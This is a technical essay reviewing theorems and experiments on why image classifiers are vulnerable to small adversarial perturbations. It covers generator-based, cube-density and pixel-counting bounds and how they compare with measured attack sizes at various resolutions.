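In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), the third reviewer considered a generator of human faces. Halfway between the input numbers for two people's faces are the numbers for a third face, which the generator is at least as likely to produce. A classifier that must name one of the two people can easily get this face "wrong", but so could anybody. The reviewer argued that a smooth generator necessarily produces many such in-between pictures and that the theorem measures how common they are. The reviewer thought the result was unrelated to networks' failures on real photographs, because real photographs have gaps between the classes. The reviewer kept this objection after reading the authors' reply, but still recommended publication.

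Another theorem in the same paper supports the reviewer. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of pictures, and neither has classes that are too large. Then for at least 83% − 2δ of pictures, there is a single change of length 2L that alters both classifiers' answers. Fawzi and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why one perturbation often fools several networks, but the theorem also applies when one of the two classifiers is the correct labelling. For a network with a 5% error rate, it then guarantees that on at least 73% of pictures, some change of this length alters both the network's answer and the correct label.

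Fawzi and colleagues' limit holds for every classifier, including a person. They concluded that if people withstand small changes to images, a smooth generator with very many Gaussian inputs can't be a good model of natural images. They found the limits at 100 inputs large enough to be compatible with human vision, but warned that a contradiction could arise for more complex images that need more inputs. This argument assumes that L stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. The same reviewer questioned that assumption, since enlarging the pictures makes L grow in proportion.

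Fawzi and colleagues mention the option of using a separate generator for each class. This avoids in-between pictures, because no path through the Gaussian numbers then leads from a cat to a dog. But it also defeats the argument from class sizes. A perfect classifier labels everything from the cat generator "cat", so the set outside the class has probability zero and there is nothing to expand.

Zhang and colleagues proved their 2020 bound for these generators, and it again requires an error rate. Their results for handwritten digits show how much the in-between pictures contribute. With one generator per digit, L was between 7.8 and 11.0. At an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 and an error rate of 1.5% on every digit, the bound implies only that the risk is at least 2.8%. The most robust network they trained at that budget failed on 41.1% of the generated digits.

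When Zhang and colleagues trained a single generator on all ten digits, L was 27.01. They report that the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues is vacuous for this generator at budgets up to 3.0, because its upper limit on robustness is above 100%. A limit above 100% can only come from one of the theorem's simplified forms. For ten equal classes, the exact sum puts at least 18% of the pictures within 3.0 of a different label. The class-size bound is therefore over six times as strong as the error-rate bound here, but it applies to a collection that includes blends of a 3 and an 8.

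### The cube and the peak density

A generator isn't necessary if one knows how densely the images of a class are packed. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, treat an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. For each class, U is the peak of its probability density. It equals 1 if the images fill the cube evenly, and at least 2 if they occupy half of it or less. If the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to a class, then a random image of that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

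1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent. The proof in the paper's appendix gives π, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues pointed out.

The proof uses a generator that applies Φ to each of n Gaussian numbers, which gives a point distributed uniformly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so the generator is very smooth, with L about 0.4. The Gaussian inequality then shows that the points of a class region farther than ε from its boundary have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The class's density is at most U, so the probability that it produces one of these points is at most U times their volume.

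For evenly spread images, the formula gives a bound of 99.3% at ε = 1, in any number of dimensions. This is a strong result because two random images of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart, so a perturbation of size 1 is small by comparison.

At a budget of 0.5, however, the formula is positive only when U is below 6.9. Ten non-overlapping classes can't all meet this condition, because at least one fills a tenth of the cube or less and so has a U of at least 10. Shafahi and colleagues also give a sharper form that uses the share of the cube assigned to the class. For a share of one tenth, it stays positive until U reaches about 178.

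That is still an extremely low density in 3,072 dimensions. If a class leaves out just 0.2% of each value's range, so that no value is above 0.998, its U is already above 178. If it leaves out 10% of each range, U is at least e³²⁴, and the formula is negative up to a distance of about 10, half the typical distance between two pictures. Real images are confined far more tightly, since neighbouring pixels have similar colours.

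Shafahi and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which the images lie on a lower-dimensional surface and U is infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class a positive volume and makes U finite, but not small. Noise of up to eight grey levels either way on a CIFAR-10 picture guarantees only that U is at most about e⁸⁵⁰⁵. At that density the formula requires a distance of 52, close to the 55.4 between an all-black picture and an all-white one.

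In the ℓ∞ norm, the cube bound is weak even for evenly spread images. If 1,000 classes of equal size together fill the cube, the sharper form guarantees a change of label for only about 12% of images at the ImageNet budget of 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets in the cube expand almost this slowly, so a better proof wouldn't improve the bound much.

They also tested whether the number of pixels matters by itself, using MNIST digits enlarged b times by repeating pixels. They proved that the distance at which every classifier is vulnerable grows by a factor of b, as the implied radius did in the earlier example of enlarged pictures. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule. The distance at which their accuracy collapsed doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side, and doubled again at 112. Networks with standard training became more fragile as the digits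 grew, which the theorem shows is a weakness of the training rather than of the task.

A CIFAR-10 network was much easier to attack than an MNIST network with 56-by-56-pixel inputs, although their inputs have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136). Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a lower U for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are more varied. This is plausible, but the formula can't confirm it because it gives a negative value for both datasets at the distances they tested.

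### Counting every possible image

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, remove every assumption about the data by giving equal weight to all the images that a file format can store. Their theorem covers any class that contains at most half of these images. For images of n by n pixels with h colour channels, fewer than a share r of the images in the class keep their label under every change to

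2 + n√((h/2)·ln(2/r))

pixel values. For the ℓ2 norm and b bits per value, they also prove a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, √(2 ln(2/r)) + 2n√h/2ᵇ. The table gives both for colour images with eight bits per value.

| Image size | Share of the class within reach | Values changed | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | half | 48 of 3,072 | 2.1 |
| 32 × 32 | 99% | 92 of 3,072 | 3.7 |
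| 224 × 224 | half | 325 of 150,528 | 4.7 |
| 224 × 224 | 99% | 633 of 150,528 | 6.3 |

The number of changed values grows in proportion to n while the total grows as n², so the share falls from 1.6% at CIFAR-10 size to 0.2% at ImageNet size. Dai and Gifford describe this rate of growth as the best possible in their later conference paper, *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*. The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the values and labels the image "dark" or "bright". At 32 × 32, at least half of the dark images keep that label after any change to four values.

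The Euclidean limit of 2.1 is about four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. If the exact inequality for the cube replaces the rougher one that Dai and Gifford use, the same proof gives a limit of about 0.7, most of which is an allowance for rounding to 256 levels. That is not far from the usual ℓ2 budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, the theorem gives no useful bound because the limit approaches 1, the full range from black to white.

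The difficulty is that the theorem counts every possible image, and nearly all of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10 size look like static. If a class contains a tenth of these images, the 1% of the class that the second row of the table leaves out still has about 10⁷³⁹⁵ members, which could include every photograph that anyone will ever take. So although the theorem is true of every image classifier, it implies nothing about any photograph.

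Dai and Gifford also apply the theorem to people. They imagine a person who labels each image that appears on a monitor, or leaves it unlabelled if it shows nothing recognisable. If at least half of all possible images go unlabelled, the theorem covers the class of labelled images, so a small change can make most of them meaningless. Their example is a line drawing of a parachute, which alters few pixels but is obvious on top of a photograph or static. By this argument, human vision isn't robust to such changes and shouldn't be, and neither should a computer vision system meant to match it. "Small" here refers to the number of altered pixels, and a change to 48 values can be plainly visible.

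### How little of the cube a class fills

The boxes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted around image classes also give an estimate of the density that the cube bound depends on. If a class's box has volume e^(−λn), the peak density U is at least e^(λn), and the cube bound becomes at most

1 − exp(λn − πε²)/(2πε).

The bound is useful only if πε² is about as large as λn, so the root-mean-square change per value has to be about √(λ/π) of the full range. The table gives the average λ over the classes of each collection and this minimum change.

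| Pixels a side | Vegetable seeds | Food | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.80 (50%) | 0.82 (51%) | 1.28 (64%) |
| 48 | 1.34 (65%) | 1.17 (61%) | 1.66 (73%) |
| 64 | 1.82 (76%) | 1.53 (70%) | 2.02 (80%) |
| 96 | 2.91 (96%) | 2.27 (85%) | 2.70 (93%) |

For the vegetable seeds at 32 pixels a side, λn is 0.80 × 3,072, or about 2,458. At a budget of 0.5, πε² is 0.8, and the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is about −10¹⁰⁶⁶. The bound rises above zero only at a distance of about 28. A change of 27.7 can turn any image of this size into a uniform grey, so the theorem begins to guarantee a change of label only when the adversary can erase the image completely.

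At 96 pixels, the required change is 96% of the full range for every value. If λ exceeded π, the bound would be negative at every distance that fits inside the cube.

Most of the 30,000 or more images per class are altered copies, which weakens these estimates. Each seed class has only 300 originals, and each food class has 500. The researchers describe the copying as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Altered copies of 300 pictures probably vary in fewer ways than 30,000 new pictures would, so the box may be too thin in many directions.

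The problem is worse at high resolution, where 30,000 images barely outnumber the 27,648 dimensions. Even for independent Gaussian images, a standard result on random matrices implies that this shortage would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels but only 0.03 at 32, so part of the upward trend is an artefact of having too few images. The shortage is less likely to affect the sign of the bound. Successful attacks in the same study typically had a mean squared change of 10⁻⁴ or less per value, and at that size the bound would stay negative even if every λ were 500 times too high.

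A negative bound leaves open whether a robust classifier exists. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* gives a small-volume condition for inputs scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. A classifier can withstand ℓ2 changes of size ε on all but a share δ of these inputs only if at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). Such a classifier exists if every class has nearly all of its probability in a set of its own and almost none within 2ε of the other classes' sets. The box volumes are evidence about the small-volume condition, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation condition generally intractable to check for real images.

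### Attacks at higher resolution

The same researchers extended the cube argument to targeted attacks, in which the adversary chooses the new label. If the target class occupies at least a share V of the cube, the adversary needs an extra distance of at most √(ln(1/V)/π), which is 0.86 for a tenth of the cube and 1.48 for a thousandth. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so it becomes negligible compared with the length of a large image. Like the original bound, the result requires a limit on U that the researchers' own data violate.

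The 192 networks that they attacked covered every combination of four architectures, four training methods (standard training and three defences), four resolutions and three image collections. The next table shows, for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions, the size of change that was enough to make it mislabel nine in ten of the images it had labelled correctly. For the generated images, the task was to identify which of ten programs had made each one.

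| Collection | RMS change, 64 pixels | RMS change, 400 pixels | Euclidean length, 64 pixels | Euclidean length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated images | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Apart from a few small reversals, the change per value fell as resolution rose for every architecture and defence. The same was true of targeted attacks. On the food photographs, targeted attacks required 3.6 times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks at 64 pixels a side and 2.6 times at 400.

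The enlarged MNIST digits provide a baseline for these results. If the larger photographs were only magnified copies of the small ones, the limits for the best possible classifier would stay the same per value, and their Euclidean length would grow 6.25-fold. In fact, the length grew only 1.3- to 2.6-fold. For a standard ResNet-50 on the generated images, it fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

Larger photographs contain new detail, and a classifier that relies on faint detail can be easier to fool. The effect was largest for the generated images, where the differences between classes are subtle. But standard networks also became more fragile on enlarged digits, which contain no new detail, so some of the decline in robustness on photographs may come from how networks learn.
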